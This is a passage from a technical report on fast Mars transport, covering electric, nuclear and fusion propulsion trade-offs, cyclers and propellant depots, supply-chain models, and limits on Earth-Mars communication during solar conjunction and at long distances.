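| 2,200 s | 1,450 kg | 360 kg | 1,810 kg |
| 4,400 s | 725 kg | 725 kg | 1,450 kg |
| 8,900 s | 360 kg | 1,450 kg | 1,810 kg |

If the trip has a fixed delta-v instead of a fixed thrust, the best exhaust speed is lower by roughly half that delta-v. For a delta-v of 10 km/s, the best exhaust speed is about 38 km/s, or a specific impulse of about 3,900 seconds.

The characteristic speed also shows what a shorter trip costs. If the exhaust speed can vary during the flight, the largest share of the ship's starting mass that can be payload and structure is

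(1 − delta-v ÷ characteristic speed)²

For a delta-v of 10 km/s, a year of thrust allows a payload fraction of 59%. Three months of thrust halves the characteristic speed and allows only 29%. To carry 59% in three months, the power system would have to weigh 5 kg per kilowatt instead of 20, and in practice less, because a faster trip also needs more delta-v. Dankanich and colleagues set a similar requirement for six-month round trips to Mars, at under 5 kg per kilowatt and preferably under 1. The lecture calls missions with plenty of time and a light power system "trucking", and hurried missions with a heavy one "sports-car" missions.

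These formulas are for first estimates. Ion thrusters are more efficient at higher exhaust speeds, which raises the best specific impulse. Sunlight at Mars is about 43% as strong as at Earth, so solar panels deliver much less power per kilogram by the end of the trip. Swanson's *The Other "Rocket Equation"* re-derives a classic formula for power-limited rockets and notes that it holds only when thrust accelerates the ship much more strongly than gravity does. A heavily loaded cargo ship spiralling slowly away from Earth does not meet that condition.

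### Slow cargo and fast crews

Mission designers usually send people and cargo on separate ships. The mission in *Comparison of Four Space Propulsion Methods for Reducing Transfer Times* (2015) sends most of the cargo by a slower path that needs less propellant, which also makes the crew's ship much lighter. Kingdon's crew ships need 15 refuelling flights each, while his slower cargo ships need only four.

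Crews benefit from shorter trips. In space, people absorb about 1.8 millisieverts of cosmic radiation a day, so a 90-day trip exposes them to half the dose of a 180-day trip. They also lose roughly 1% of their bone mass a month. Maiwald and colleagues assume that each person needs 3.8 kg of supplies a day with current recycling, so a crew of 12 would need about four tonnes less for a trip 90 days shorter. Wooster and colleagues expect transit time to matter little for cargo missions.

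Trip time still matters when cargo is expensive or somebody is waiting for it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *16.522 Space Propulsion Problem Set 1* considers a 150 kg satellite that climbs to its working orbit on electric thrusters. Each kilogram of propellant adds $30,000 to the cost and each day of thrusting adds $1,150, so a day costs as much as 38 grams of propellant. Students then look for the design that delivers the most payload per day for each dollar of these added costs. Another study of electric thrusters, *Optimization of electric propulsion systems considering specific power*, also includes a transport rate, which raises the best specific impulse for high-delta-v trips.

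For Mars cargo, if capital costs 10% a year, arriving 90 days earlier saves about 2.5% of the cargo's value. In the Starship example, even without a braking burn, the faster ship delivers 155 tonnes instead of 236, so transport costs about 50% more per tonne. The faster trip is then worth the extra cost only if the cargo's value is at least about 20 times the cost of shipping it slowly. Steel and digging machines are unlikely to be worth that much, but computer chips might be, as might a spare part needed to restart a factory.

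Speed has a different value for a machine sent to learn something, because arriving earlier gives its team more time before the next launch. A 90-day transit leaves 690 days instead of 521, so a team that needs 600 could use every window instead of every second one. A team that needs 521 days or fewer gains no launches. A slow electric cargo ship that takes 500 days to arrive leaves only 280, so a team that needs 400 would miss every second window.

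Shorter flights return samples from Mars sooner, but by less than the flight time saved. The first crew in Kingdon's study would leave Earth on 30 April 2033, leave Mars on 2 July 2035 and land at the end of September 2035, after 883 days. A round trip on Hohmann transfers takes 972 days. The crew would spend 338 fewer days in flight but 249 more on Mars, waiting for the planets to align. Any rocks they bring back would reach Earth 11 weeks after the next fast ship had left.

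## Design studies and tests of nuclear and fusion propulsion

A chemical rocket gets all its energy from the propellant it burns, and no chemical engine in service has a specific impulse much above 450 seconds. A nuclear engine gets its energy from a reactor instead, so it can expel its propellant faster. Most proposals for trips to Mars much shorter than three months rely on nuclear engines.

### Heating hydrogen in a reactor

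A nuclear thermal rocket pumps liquid hydrogen through channels in a uranium reactor, which heats the hydrogen without burning it. The hot gas then escapes through a nozzle. Hydrogen is the lightest gas, so it leaves faster than any other gas would at the same temperature.

The exhaust speed of a nuclear thermal rocket grows with the square root of the hydrogen's temperature, which is limited because the reactor fuel that heats the hydrogen has to stay solid. According to the National Academies' *Space Nuclear Propulsion for Human Mars Exploration* (2021), a specific impulse of 900 seconds requires hydrogen at about 2,700 kelvin (2,400 °C). Doubling the specific impulse to 1,800 seconds would take nearly 11,000 kelvin, and no known material is solid at that temperature.

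With a nuclear engine at a specific impulse of 900 seconds, a ship that weighs 100 tonnes before a 3.7 km/s burn weighs 66 tonnes after it. With a hydrogen-oxygen engine at 450 seconds, it weighs 43 tonnes. The gain is larger on fast trips. Kingdon's 90-day trip in 2035 takes 4.6 km/s to leave Earth orbit and about 3 km/s to brake before entering the Martian atmosphere. After both burns, a 1,000-tonne ship would have about 420 tonnes left with a nuclear engine, compared with about 130 tonnes with his chemical engine. The reactor, its shield and the tanks would use up part of that gain. The nuclear ship would need 580 tonnes of liquid hydrogen, which fills about 8,000 cubic metres and has to stay at 20 kelvin.

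This engine could not reach Mars in 45 days. Leaving Earth orbit and stopping at Mars that quickly takes a total change in velocity of roughly 30 km/s, which would leave about 3% of the starting mass for the engine, tanks and cargo together.

The National Academies' committee assessed a slower mission that NASA specified for 2039. Four people would travel to Mars, two would spend 30 days on the surface, and all four would return within 750 days. The usual mission takes about 900 days, with 500 or more at Mars. For the 750-day mission, the committee estimated that the engines would need 70 to 210 tonnes of hydrogen and run for four hours in total.

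The best evidence that such engines can work comes from ground tests. Between 1955 and 1973, the US government's Rover and NERVA programmes built and tested 22 reactors, according to the National Academies. The Pewee reactor heated hydrogen to 2,550 kelvin during two 20-minute runs at its full power of 500 megawatts. That temperature corresponds to a specific impulse of 875 seconds in a vacuum with an ideal nozzle. However, the coating on much of the reactor's fuel cracked. XE-Prime, the test engine closest to a flight design, started 28 times, but its specific impulse reached only about 710 seconds, and some parts, such as pump bearings, had to be replaced during testing.

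The tests also revealed faults that nobody had designed for. In Kiwi B4A, an early reactor, the flow of hydrogen shook the core. Engineers tested and destroyed at least two more reactors to find and fix the cause, without having to wait for a launch. The government cancelled the work when its priorities changed, and nobody has flown a nuclear thermal engine. As of 2021, simulation tools still could not reliably predict such vibration, and no test data existed for engines using the less enriched uranium that designers now prefer.

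### Why DARPA cancelled DRACO

The most recent attempt to fly a nuclear thermal rocket was the Demonstration Rocket for Agile Cislunar Operations (DRACO). DARPA, the US military's research agency, began the program in 2020. NASA joined in 2023, committing up to $300 million, and hoped for a flight as soon as 2027.

DARPA planned to wait until the reactor was in space to switch it on, to avoid a difficult ground test. But in 2024 the Department of Energy required one, which would have taken years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Scientific American's *Can NASA launch a nuclear mission to Mars by 2028?* (2026). DARPA cancelled the project in 2025.

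Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025) reports that DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, gave cost as the main reason for ending DRACO. SpaceX had made launches so much cheaper that the propellant savings no longer justified the expense of developing a nuclear engine. He also thought that nuclear electric propulsion was probably the better long-term choice. The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power* adds that, according to McHenry, DARPA did not want to pay for improving other agencies' test facilities and had probably underestimated the risks of launching a reactor.

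The argument from launch costs is strong for cargo, since more tanker flights can replace a more efficient engine, though it depends partly on Starship reaching the prices SpaceX hopes for. It is weaker for trips much shorter than 90 days, because the rocket equation makes the chemical ship impossibly large however cheap its propellant is.

### Generating electricity for ion thrusters

On a nuclear electric ship, the reactor heats a fluid that drives a generator, and the electricity runs ion thrusters. As on any electric ship, performance depends on how much the power system weighs per kilowatt.

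Much of that weight is equipment for getting rid of heat. A generator that turns 20% of the reactor's heat into electricity produces four megawatts of waste heat for each megawatt of power. The ship can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. At 500 kelvin, a perfect panel radiates about 7 kilowatts per square metre from its two faces, so four megawatts would need about 560 square metres. Running the panels at 600 kelvin would halve the area but would also reduce the temperature difference that drives the generator.

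For the 2039 mission, the National Academies estimated that a ship would need one to two megawatts of electricity from a system weighing no more than 20 kg per kilowatt. It would also need a chemical engine to help it leave Earth and to enter and leave Mars orbit. New Space Economy's *Mars Transportation Assessment Study (NASA 2023)*, a summary of a later NASA study, gives a mass in Earth orbit of 678 tonnes for a ship with both electric and chemical engines and 934 tonnes for a nuclear thermal ship. The lighter ship would take about 3 years, compared with about 2.5 for the nuclear thermal one.

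The power levels that engineers have actually tested are far lower, as the National Academies' survey of past programmes shows:

| Hardware | Electrical power | Test |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP-10A reactor | 0.5 kW | 43 days in Earth orbit, 1965 |
| Generator driven by a boiling fluid (SNAP-50) | 150 kW | On the ground, 1965 |
| Mercury ion thruster | 200 kW | On the ground, 1968 |
| Generator driven by hot gas (Prometheus) | 12 kW | On the ground, 2005 |
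| Gas-driven generator connected to an ion thruster (Prometheus) | 2 kW | 800 hours on the ground |

SNAP-10A is the only reactor the United States has put into orbit. It shut down after a non-nuclear part failed, but a similar reactor on the ground ran for more than 10,000 hours. The Soviet Union launched dozens of reactors, often to power spy satellites, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports NASA Plans Nuclear-Powered Mars Spacecraft by 2028* (2026).

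The United States has since spent nearly $20 billion on space nuclear programmes without launching another reactor. Bhavya Lal, a former NASA official who co-wrote a study of them, told The Space Review that the physics, money and people were available, but that the programmes lacked a mission that needed a reactor. She also said that agencies tended to start with overly ambitious systems.

### Space Reactor-1 Freedom

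NASA now plans a much smaller first step, Space Reactor-1 Freedom (SR-1), which is to carry three helicopters to Mars and test nuclear electric propulsion in deep space for the first time. NASA's *Space Reactor-1 Freedom* describes a spacecraft of about 12 tonnes with a 20-kilowatt reactor. The spacecraft reuses a 48-kilowatt solar-electric propulsion module from Gateway, a planned lunar space station that NASA has put on hold.

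When NASA announced the mission in March 2026, the reactor was to start within 48 hours of launch, and the trip was to take about a year, according to Nuclear News' *NASA announces plan for space nuclear propulsion by 2028* (2026). After a design review in October, NASA planned to use the reactor for less of the trip. The reactor will start after the spacecraft leaves Earth orbit, run while engineers collect data, and then shut down. Solar arrays will supply power for the cruise, and the reactor will restart after the helicopters are delivered. Better shielding also allowed NASA to choose a shorter boom between the reactor and the rest of the spacecraft. NASA had not yet decided how much power the reactor would produce, how long it would run or how many radiator panels it would need.

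A cruise of about a year is no faster than a chemical spacecraft's, which takes 259 days on a Hohmann transfer. Twenty kilowatts is too little to change the speed of a 12-tonne spacecraft much. If its thrusters had a specific impulse of 2,600 seconds and an efficiency of 60%, which are plausible values, the reactor's full power would produce just under one newton of thrust. That would change the spacecraft's speed by about 7 metres per second each day, or 0.2 km/s in a month. Andrew Higgins, an aerospace engineer at McGill University, told Scientific American that SR-1 might be a fine test of a reactor but would neither shorten the mission nor increase its payload. He considers solar power far more efficient for most trips in the inner solar system.

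The schedule is tight, with launch set for late 2028 at the earliest, according to Marfa Public Radio's *NASA wants to send a nuclear-powered spacecraft to Mars and beyond*. NASA says that Idaho National Laboratory was still designing and developing the reactor in October 2026, and that the March plan allowed January to October 2028 for assembling and testing the whole spacecraft. Jeff Foust of SpaceNews reported in June that members of two National Academies boards were sceptical. One said that two years is closer to the development time of a cubesat, a satellite small enough to carry by hand. NASA had no cost estimate at that point and called the schedule ambitious. Newsroom America reports a more confident view from Philip Metzger, a spaceflight engineering researcher at the Florida Space Institute, who calls the technology "very doable".

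If SR-1 misses its window, the next one comes around January 2031, so even a short overrun could delay the launch by two years. The reactor test does not have to wait for a window, since a spacecraft could run it anywhere beyond Earth orbit. Scientific American suggests that NASA chose Mars partly because a launch window justifies a fast schedule and the funding to meet it.

### How light a fast ship's power system must be

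A nuclear electric ship can thrust for the whole trip, so its speed changes continuously. The difficulty of such a trip depends on its acceleration, a, squared and added up over the flight:

J = ∫ a² dt

The largest share of the starting mass that can be payload and structure is then

(1 − √(α × J ÷ 2η))²

where α is the mass of the power and propulsion system per watt and η is its efficiency. This is the payload formula for a fixed delta-v in a more general form. Without gravity, a ship that starts and ends at rest and covers a distance d in a time t has a J of at least 12 × d² ÷ t³. Halving the time therefore multiplies J by eight, and the power system must weigh an eighth as much per kilowatt to carry the same payload.

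The table gives rough values for Mars that include the Sun's gravity and treat both planets' orbits as circles. The ship starts just outside Earth's gravity and matches speeds with Mars on arrival. It weighs 400 tonnes, of which 100 are payload and structure, 100 are the power and propulsion system and 200 are propellant. The efficiency is 60%.

| One-way trip | J | Power and propulsion system | Electrical power |
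|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 13 m²/s³ | 20 kg per kW | 5 MW |
| 90 days | 140 m²/s³ | 2 kg per kW | 50 MW |
| 45 days | 1,200 m²/s³ | 0.25 kg per kW | 400 MW |

The committee's target of 20 kg per kilowatt thus corresponds to a trip of about six months, which chemical rockets can already make. A 90-day trip would require the whole system to weigh a tenth as much, or 2 kg per kilowatt. The radiators alone would have weighed 10.1 kg per kilowatt in the design for Prometheus, a 200-kilowatt NASA project that ended in 2005. Dankanich and colleagues' limit of 5 kg per kilowatt for six-month round trips is in the same range as the 90-day figure.

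Chemical engines could help the ship leave Earth, and the Martian atmosphere could help it stop, so a real design might manage with a heavier power system. But the figure for 45 days is so far from anything tested that this help would probably not be enough.

### Fusion

A fusion reactor releases energy by joining light nuclei, such as those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to be a plasma at around 100 million degrees, either held by magnetic fields or compressed so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart. In most rocket designs, a magnetic nozzle directs some of this plasma backward. The exhaust touches no solid part, so it can be far hotter than the hydrogen in a nuclear thermal engine. The ship also may not need a generator to produce most of its thrust.

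Waste heat is still a problem. Deuterium-tritium fusion releases about 80% of its energy as neutrons, which magnetic fields cannot steer. The neutrons heat the ship's structure and shielding, and radiators have to remove that heat. Fusing deuterium with helium-3 produces far fewer neutrons but needs a hotter plasma, and helium-3 is very scarce. A fusion ship also has to carry its magnets or lasers, and all of that mass counts towards the kilograms per kilowatt in the table.

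The measured results so far come from large machines on the ground. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a small fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid for that shot. The experiment did not measure thrust, and the machine fills a building the size of a sports stadium.

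Futurism reported a start-up's claim that its fusion rocket could halve the travel time to Mars. If that means 90 days instead of 180, the engine would need to weigh roughly 2 kg per kilowatt, including everything that keeps the reaction going. Testing the claim would require weighing a complete engine and running it long enough to measure its net power and thrust. Making a plasma inside a thruster is not enough, because ordinary ion thrusters do that too.

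### What faster engines would do to the iteration cycle

Earth and Mars align about every 780 days, however fast a ship's engines are. A team has 690 days between arrival and the next launch after a 90-day trip, and 735 after a 45-day trip. Cutting the trip from 90 days to 45 would therefore help only teams that need between 690 and 735 days, and it would take about eight times as much power per kilogram.

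Wider launch windows could matter more. A team that needs 540 days to prepare after a Hohmann transfer misses the best departure date by 19 days, but a ship with spare delta-v could leave when the team is ready instead of waiting for the next window. The National Academies compare a chemical engine with a specific impulse of 480 seconds and a nuclear thermal engine with one of 825 seconds on short-stay missions. The nuclear ship's required mass varies about half as much between launch opportunities as the chemical ship's, and some opportunities are not feasible with chemical engines.

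A ship with a powerful enough engine could, in principle, leave on any date. On a 90-day trip near the best alignment, thrust must move the ship about 75 million kilometres from where it would have coasted. At the worst alignment that distance is more than five times as large, and because J grows with the square of distance, the engine would need roughly thirty times as much power per kilogram. This is several times more than a 45-day trip needs at the best alignment, and the ship would also have to steer around the Sun.

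Faster engines could shorten the cycle most for missions that return samples. Short-stay missions avoid most of the 454-day wait at Mars by flying one leg at a poor alignment, usually passing about as close to the Sun as Venus does. They need more delta-v but last only 400 to 750 days. If the samples came back after 400 days, a team would have 380 days to study them and finish the next machine. That machine could leave 780 days after the first, instead of 1,560 days with Hohmann transfers. The 750 days allowed for the 2039 mission would leave the team only 30 days for this work.

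## Logistics models of cyclers, depots and steady cargo flow

A base on Mars would use supplies every day, but launch windows for low-energy cargo flights open only about once every 26 months. To deal with this mismatch, planners have proposed permanent infrastructure, including depots that store propellant until a window opens and cyclers, which are vehicles that travel continuously between Earth and Mars.

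### Cyclers

A cycler is a spacecraft on an orbit around the Sun that repeatedly passes Earth and Mars. Getting onto that orbit takes a lot of propellant, but staying there takes little. Buzz Aldrin proposed the best-known cycler in 1985. It repeats its path every 2.14 years, which is the synodic period of Earth and Mars. It travels from Earth to Mars in 146 days, spends about 16 months beyond Mars's orbit, and takes another 146 days to return to Earth.

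By the time the cycler returns, Earth is about a seventh of a circle further around the Sun than at the last meeting, so the cycler's orbit has to turn by the same angle. Earth's gravity can provide most of this turn by bending the cycler's path as it flies past. To get the whole turn from gravity, the cycler would have to pass 4,640 km from Earth's centre, which is about 1,700 km underground, so its engines have to supply the rest.

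The cycler never stops at Earth or Mars, so crews board it from a small craft called a taxi, which has to match its speed. The Aldrin cycler passes Earth at about 6.5 km/s and Mars at about 9.8 km/s. To catch it from low Earth orbit, a taxi needs a delta-v of about 5.0 km/s, compared with 3.6 km/s for a slower direct flight. A taxi that leaves the cycler at Mars enters the atmosphere at about 11 km/s and must lose more than twice as much energy per kilogram as a direct ship entering at 7.26 km/s.

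The table shows the mass needed in low Earth orbit, including propellant, for engines with a specific impulse of 380 seconds. It leaves out the mass of engines and tanks.

| Load | Direct flight | With a cycler |
|---|---|---|
| 60-tonne habitat | 158 t in every window | 229 t, once |
| 10-tonne crew capsule | 26 t in every window | 38 t in every window |
| 100 tonnes of cargo | 263 t | 382 t |

A cycler needs less total mass than direct flights from the second trip onwards if every direct flight takes a new habitat. It is always worse for cargo, because a taxi has to bring the cargo up to the cycler's speed, and by then the cargo is already on its way to Mars and gains nothing from the habitat. Crews gain living space and heavy radiation shielding that only have to be launched once, but they need a second cycler for the trip home because the first one takes about 21 months to get from Mars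 back to Earth.

The Aldrin cycler passes Earth once per synodic period and cannot delay its pass for a late taxi. Some other cyclers take several synodic periods to repeat their path, so operators would need several vehicles to have one available in every window. Mars flybys follow the same schedule. According to *Mission Opportunities for Human Exploration of Nearby Planetary Bodies* (2016), the flyby with the lowest delta-v uses a two-year orbit and has two launch opportunities, seven months apart, in each synodic period. The ship meets Mars on the way out if it takes one opportunity and on the way back if it takes the other.

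### Filling a depot between windows

Rockets can bring propellant to a depot in Earth orbit on any day between launch windows, and ships can fill their tanks there just before they leave. Musk says Starship will launch twice a week by the end of 2027, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space*. That rate would allow about 220 launches in the 26 months between Mars windows. Each of Kingdon's slow cargo ships takes five launches, one for the ship and four for its tankers, so 44 ships could leave together. If nothing could wait in orbit and every launch had to fall within a 30-day window, there would be time for eight launches, enough to send one ship. Starship now flies only once every few months, and at that rate even 26 months would be enough to send only one or two ships.

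Nobody has yet refuelled a ship in orbit on the scale that Mars requires. Spacecraft have transferred conventional propellants in orbit since 1978, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). Starship uses methane and oxygen, which stay liquid only when very cold. It has moved several tonnes of oxygen between its own tanks, but never between two ships. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company aims to attempt a transfer between two Starships in early 2027, as Thomas reports in *Elon Musk Says Starship Needs Just 6–8 Refueling Launches to Reach Moon*.

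Other parts of the system are further along. Starship first reached orbit on its fourteenth test flight, according to CBS News' *Watch Live*. At the end of the fifteenth, on 14 November 2026, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time. Wall (2026) notes in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* that SpaceX has not yet shown it can refly either stage quickly, which would be necessary for a fleet of tankers.

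Estimates of how many tankers one mission needs also differ. In October 2026, Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said the latest estimate for a Moon landing was around 22 refuelling flights. Musk replied that the number would be "more like 6 to 8". Thomas reports that NASA's Artemis programme manager said this was closer to SpaceX's plans, but NASA's administrator described it as Starship's "ultimate potential end state". A calculation from the rocket's current performance gives about two dozen, according to TecnoAndroid's *Starship, servono circa 22 lanci per il lander lunare di Artemis*. The low figure therefore seems to depend on a better Starship than the one now flying. To deliver the 1,500 tonnes of propellant that Kingdon assumes for a Mars ship, six to eight tankers would each have to carry about 190 to 250 tonnes. With 22 tankers, about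 70 tonnes each would be enough if no propellant were lost.

Some of the propellant will escape, though. Sunlight warms the tanks and boils some of the liquid, and the depot then has to vent the gas or cool it back into liquid. TecnoAndroid points out that neither NASA nor SpaceX yet knows how much methane and oxygen will boil off in orbit, or how efficient the transfer will be. The next table gives the number of 100-tonne tankers needed to collect 1,500 tonnes in a depot at assumed rates of loss.

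| Loss per day | Two tankers a week | One a week | One a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| 1% | 21 | never full | never full |

If a depot holding 1,470 tonnes loses 1% a day, it loses about 100 tonnes a week, which is all a weekly tanker brings.

Boil-off matters more for Mars than for the Moon, because a lunar mission can leave soon after the depot is full. At two launches a week, 22 tankers take about three months to launch. If tankers fill a Mars depot steadily over a whole synodic period, the first load must last more than two years. At a boil-off rate of 0.1% a day, the depot would lose about 31% of the propellant delivered to it, and at 1% a day about 87%. Sunshades, insulation and refrigeration could reduce the loss, but they add mass and need power. Operators could also launch the cargo ships first and the tankers last, but tankers would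 still make up four-fifths of the launches, so most would have to fly long before the window.

### Stock in transit and in storage

Any supply line also has goods on the way. The amount is

stock in transit = flow × transit time

If a base on Mars receives 1,000 tonnes of cargo a month and the trip takes nine months, 9,000 tonnes are in transit at any moment. Someone has already paid for this cargo, but the base cannot use it yet.

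That calculation assumes ships arrive every month. If they arrive together once every 26 months, each fleet has to bring 26,000 tonnes. The base stores all of it at first and uses the last of it as the next fleet lands, so it holds 13,000 tonnes on average. It would need another 26,000 tonnes in reserve to survive the loss of one fleet.

Supplying Mars with 1,000 tonnes a month means sending about 26,000 tonnes at each launch window, which takes 260 Starships carrying 100 tonnes each. If the ships return to Earth on Hohmann transfers, the round trip takes 972 days, and they arrive 192 days after the next fleet has left. The supply would therefore require two fleets, or 520 ships, unless the ships stay on Mars and SpaceX builds new ones.

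Slow electric cargo ships could reduce the storage needed on Mars. A ship that thrusts for months can leave on a wider range of dates, since it can make up for a poor alignment with a longer flight, and its cargo can arrive over a longer season. If deliveries are spread evenly over 13 of the 26 months, the base receives 2,000 tonnes a month during the season and uses 1,000, so its stock peaks at 13,000 tonnes instead of 26,000. However, if each trip takes 500 days, an average of about 16,400 tonnes is in transit instead of 9,000.

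### Network models

Engineers use network models to compare such options. In *Multi-Fidelity Space Mission Planning and Infrastructure Design Framework for Space Resource Logistics* (2019), the nodes of the network are planets and orbits, and the arcs between them are trajectories. *Distributed Space Resource Logistics Architecture Optimization under Economies of Scale* (2025) describes the usual method, which treats spacecraft, crew, payload and propellant all as commodities that flow along the arcs. An optimisation program looks for the best flow that obeys these constraints:

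- **Mass balance.** Whatever leaves a node must have arrived there, come out of storage or been made on site. Commodities can also change along an arc, as when a ship burns propellant.
- **Capacity.** No flow can exceed what the spacecraft, tanks or processing plants can handle.
- **Time windows.** An arc carries goods only on the dates when the trip is possible.

*Optimisation of Categorical Choices in Exploration Mission Concepts of Operations* (2024) applies such a model to supplying a lunar base. Its network consists of Earth, low lunar orbit and the Moon's surface, with a separate copy of each for every time step. Goods can travel towards the Moon only on even-numbered steps and back only on odd-numbered ones, and the number of available vehicles limits each shipment. The model assigns each vehicle a propellant based on its specific impulse. Vehicles below 370 seconds get a propellant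 that can be stored without deep cooling, those between 370 and 420 seconds get methane and oxygen, and those above 420 seconds get hydrogen and oxygen. Each type has its own boil-off rate, so a planner can check whether a hydrogen vehicle's efficiency still outweighs its boil-off when the propellant has to be stored.

The same approach can represent the Mars supply line. With one-month steps, one arc leaves Earth orbit for Mars every 26 steps and arrives nine steps later. A depot adds arcs that stay in Earth orbit from one month to the next, with a little propellant lost on each. Electric ships add longer arcs that start on more dates. *Event-Driven Network Model for Space Mission Optimization with High-Thrust and Low-Thrust Spacecraft* (2019) handles such mixed fleets in a single network.

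In this picture, throughput is the total flow the network can carry, while a new part's latency is the time along the shortest path from the day it is finished to its arrival on Mars. A depot lets much more mass leave on the departure arc but does not add an earlier arc, so a part that just misses the fleet still takes about 35 months to reach Mars.

A ship that takes on extra propellant at a depot can leave somewhat after the window or fly faster. An electric ship could also leave between windows and deliver a part before the next fleet arrives, if the poor alignment adds less time to its trip than it saves by not waiting.

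The models also require users to specify the base's supply needs in advance. The framework in *Multi-Fidelity Space Mission Planning and Infrastructure Design Framework for Space Resource Logistics*, for instance, takes mission demands as an input. That is reasonable for food or steel, which a base uses at a fairly predictable rate, but it does not work for replacing a digging tool whose fault nobody has found yet.

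Large stocks can even make such a fault more expensive. If a team discovers it the day after a fleet lands, the base may have 26 months' supply of the faulty part, and the corrected version cannot arrive until the next fleet. Sending sheet metal and bar stock instead of finished parts would reduce this risk, because a workshop on Mars could cut the metal to a new drawing sent by radio.

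## Measured limits of deep-space communication

A drawing sent by radio from Earth takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, plus the time needed to transmit the file. It takes longer if no antenna on Earth is free to send it or if the Sun is in the way.

### Solar conjunction

Once in each synodic period, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, an alignment called solar conjunction. Signals between the planets then cross the corona, the hot, ionized gas around the Sun, whose free electrons bend and delay radio waves. Because the gas is turbulent, the signal flickers and a receiver can misread some of its bits. The corona extends far beyond the visible disc, as JPL's *For Moratorium on Sending Commands to Mars, Blame the Sun* points out, so the interference starts well before Mars disappears.

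NASA pauses commands to its Mars spacecraft around solar conjunction because a spacecraft might act on a corrupted command, whereas a corrupted photograph does little harm, according to Roy Gladden, manager of the Mars Relay Network, in JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction and Why Does It Matter* (2019). In 2015, the pause lasted from about 7 to 21 June, according to JPL's *Mars Missions to Pause Commanding in June Due to Sun* (2015). Mars was then within two degrees of the Sun in the sky, or almost four times the Sun's apparent width.

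The orbits determine how long the pause lasts. Earth gains 0.46 degrees a day on Mars, which near conjunction makes Mars appear to move about 0.28 degrees a day relative to the Sun. Mars therefore takes about 14 days to move from two degrees on one side of the Sun to two degrees on the other, and about two days to pass behind the disc. In 2023, NASA sent no commands from 11 to 25 November and, according to JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*, expected to hear nothing on two days. The 2019 pause lasted about ten days.

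The most recent conjunction peaked around 9 January 2026. Direct links were down from late December to mid-January, and the rovers and orbiters worked on their own, according to The Indian Panorama's *Mars is back from blackout* (2026). New pictures from both rovers reached Earth on 20 January, including one that Perseverance had taken five days earlier, as Behind the Black's *Communications resume with Mars* (2026) reports. Once Mars emerged from conjunction, NASA resumed its attempts to recover MAVEN, an orbiter that had last communicated on 6 December (NASA, 2026).

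For a machine that travels on a Hohmann transfer, conjunction comes about 227 days after arrival and 294 days before the next launch. The two-week communication pause takes up less than 3% of the time between arrival and that launch, so a team can usually plan around it. The pause would be more disruptive if a factory broke down on the first day of the pause and could not restart without help from Earth.

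### Sending signals around the Sun

A relay spacecraft far enough to one side of the Sun could keep Earth and Mars in contact. Jesick (2019), in *Mars Trojan Orbits for Continuous Earth-Mars Communication*, compared several families of orbits and found that Mars Trojan orbits work best. A spacecraft on such an orbit stays roughly 60 degrees ahead of or behind Mars on the planet's path around the Sun. Jesick found orbits on which a spacecraft would keep a suitable position for decades without engine burns.

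A Trojan relay would close the two-week communication gap at conjunction but add ten minutes to the signal's travel time each way. A direct signal at conjunction would travel about 378 million kilometres, which takes 21 minutes. Through the relay, it would travel 228 million kilometres between Mars and the relay and 329 million between the relay and Earth, which takes 31 minutes.

A relay could also stay much closer to Mars. *Low thrust enabled highly non-Keplerian orbits* describes one that hovers above the plane of Mars's orbit by thrusting continuously, and ESA's *New concept may enhance Earth Mars communication* describes a pair that use ion thrusters to stay in view of both planets. To appear two degrees from the Sun, a relay would need to hover about 13 million kilometres above the plane, which would add less than a minute to the signal's trip. However, resisting the Sun's pull back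 towards the plane would take about 4.7 km/s of delta-v a year. At a specific impulse of 3,500 seconds, the relay would use about an eighth of its mass as propellant every year.

Either kind of relay also has to receive the signal from Mars on an antenna small enough to launch. A 3-metre dish collects less than 1% as much power as a 34-metre dish on Earth, so a radio relay would probably carry much less data than the direct link. Using a laser could make up for some of this loss, and *How Can Optical Communications Shape the Future of Deep Space Communications* (2022) notes that a laser link between two spacecraft would not pass through any weather.

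### How data rate falls with distance

A beam spreads as it travels. At twice the distance it covers four times the area, so the same antenna collects a quarter of the power. A receiver needs a certain amount of energy to recognise each bit, so the data rate falls with the square of the distance:

far rate = near rate × (near distance ÷ far distance)²

Mars is about seven times as far from Earth at its farthest as at its nearest, so a link that carries 5 megabits per second when Mars is near carries only about 0.1 megabits per second when it is far.

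NASA's Deep Space Optical Communications experiment (DSOC) provides a check on this rule. DSOC was a laser transceiver on Psyche, a spacecraft launched in October 2023 towards a metal-rich asteroid. The measured rates in the table come from NASA's *Deep Space Optical Communications (DSOC)* and IEEE Photonics Society's *IEEE Study Presents Operational Results from NASA’s Deep Space Optical Communications Project* (2026). The last column applies the formula to the measurement at 400 million kilometres.

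| Distance | Highest measured rate | Rate expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 31 million km | 267 Mbps | about 1,400 Mbps |
| 55 million km | 267 Mbps | about 440 Mbps |
| 225 million km | 25 Mbps | 26 Mbps |
| 400 million km | 8.3 Mbps | (starting point) |

The formula matches the result at 225 million kilometres. At the two shorter distances, the equipment was running at its maximum of 267 Mbps, so it could not use the extra power.

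Radio is slower, and the IEEE Photonics Society gives typical rates of less than 1 Mbps at comparable distances. The Mars rovers send most of their data through orbiters such as the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, whose main radio link is more than ten times as fast as those of earlier missions, according to JPL's *Communications with Earth*.

### What limits a laser link

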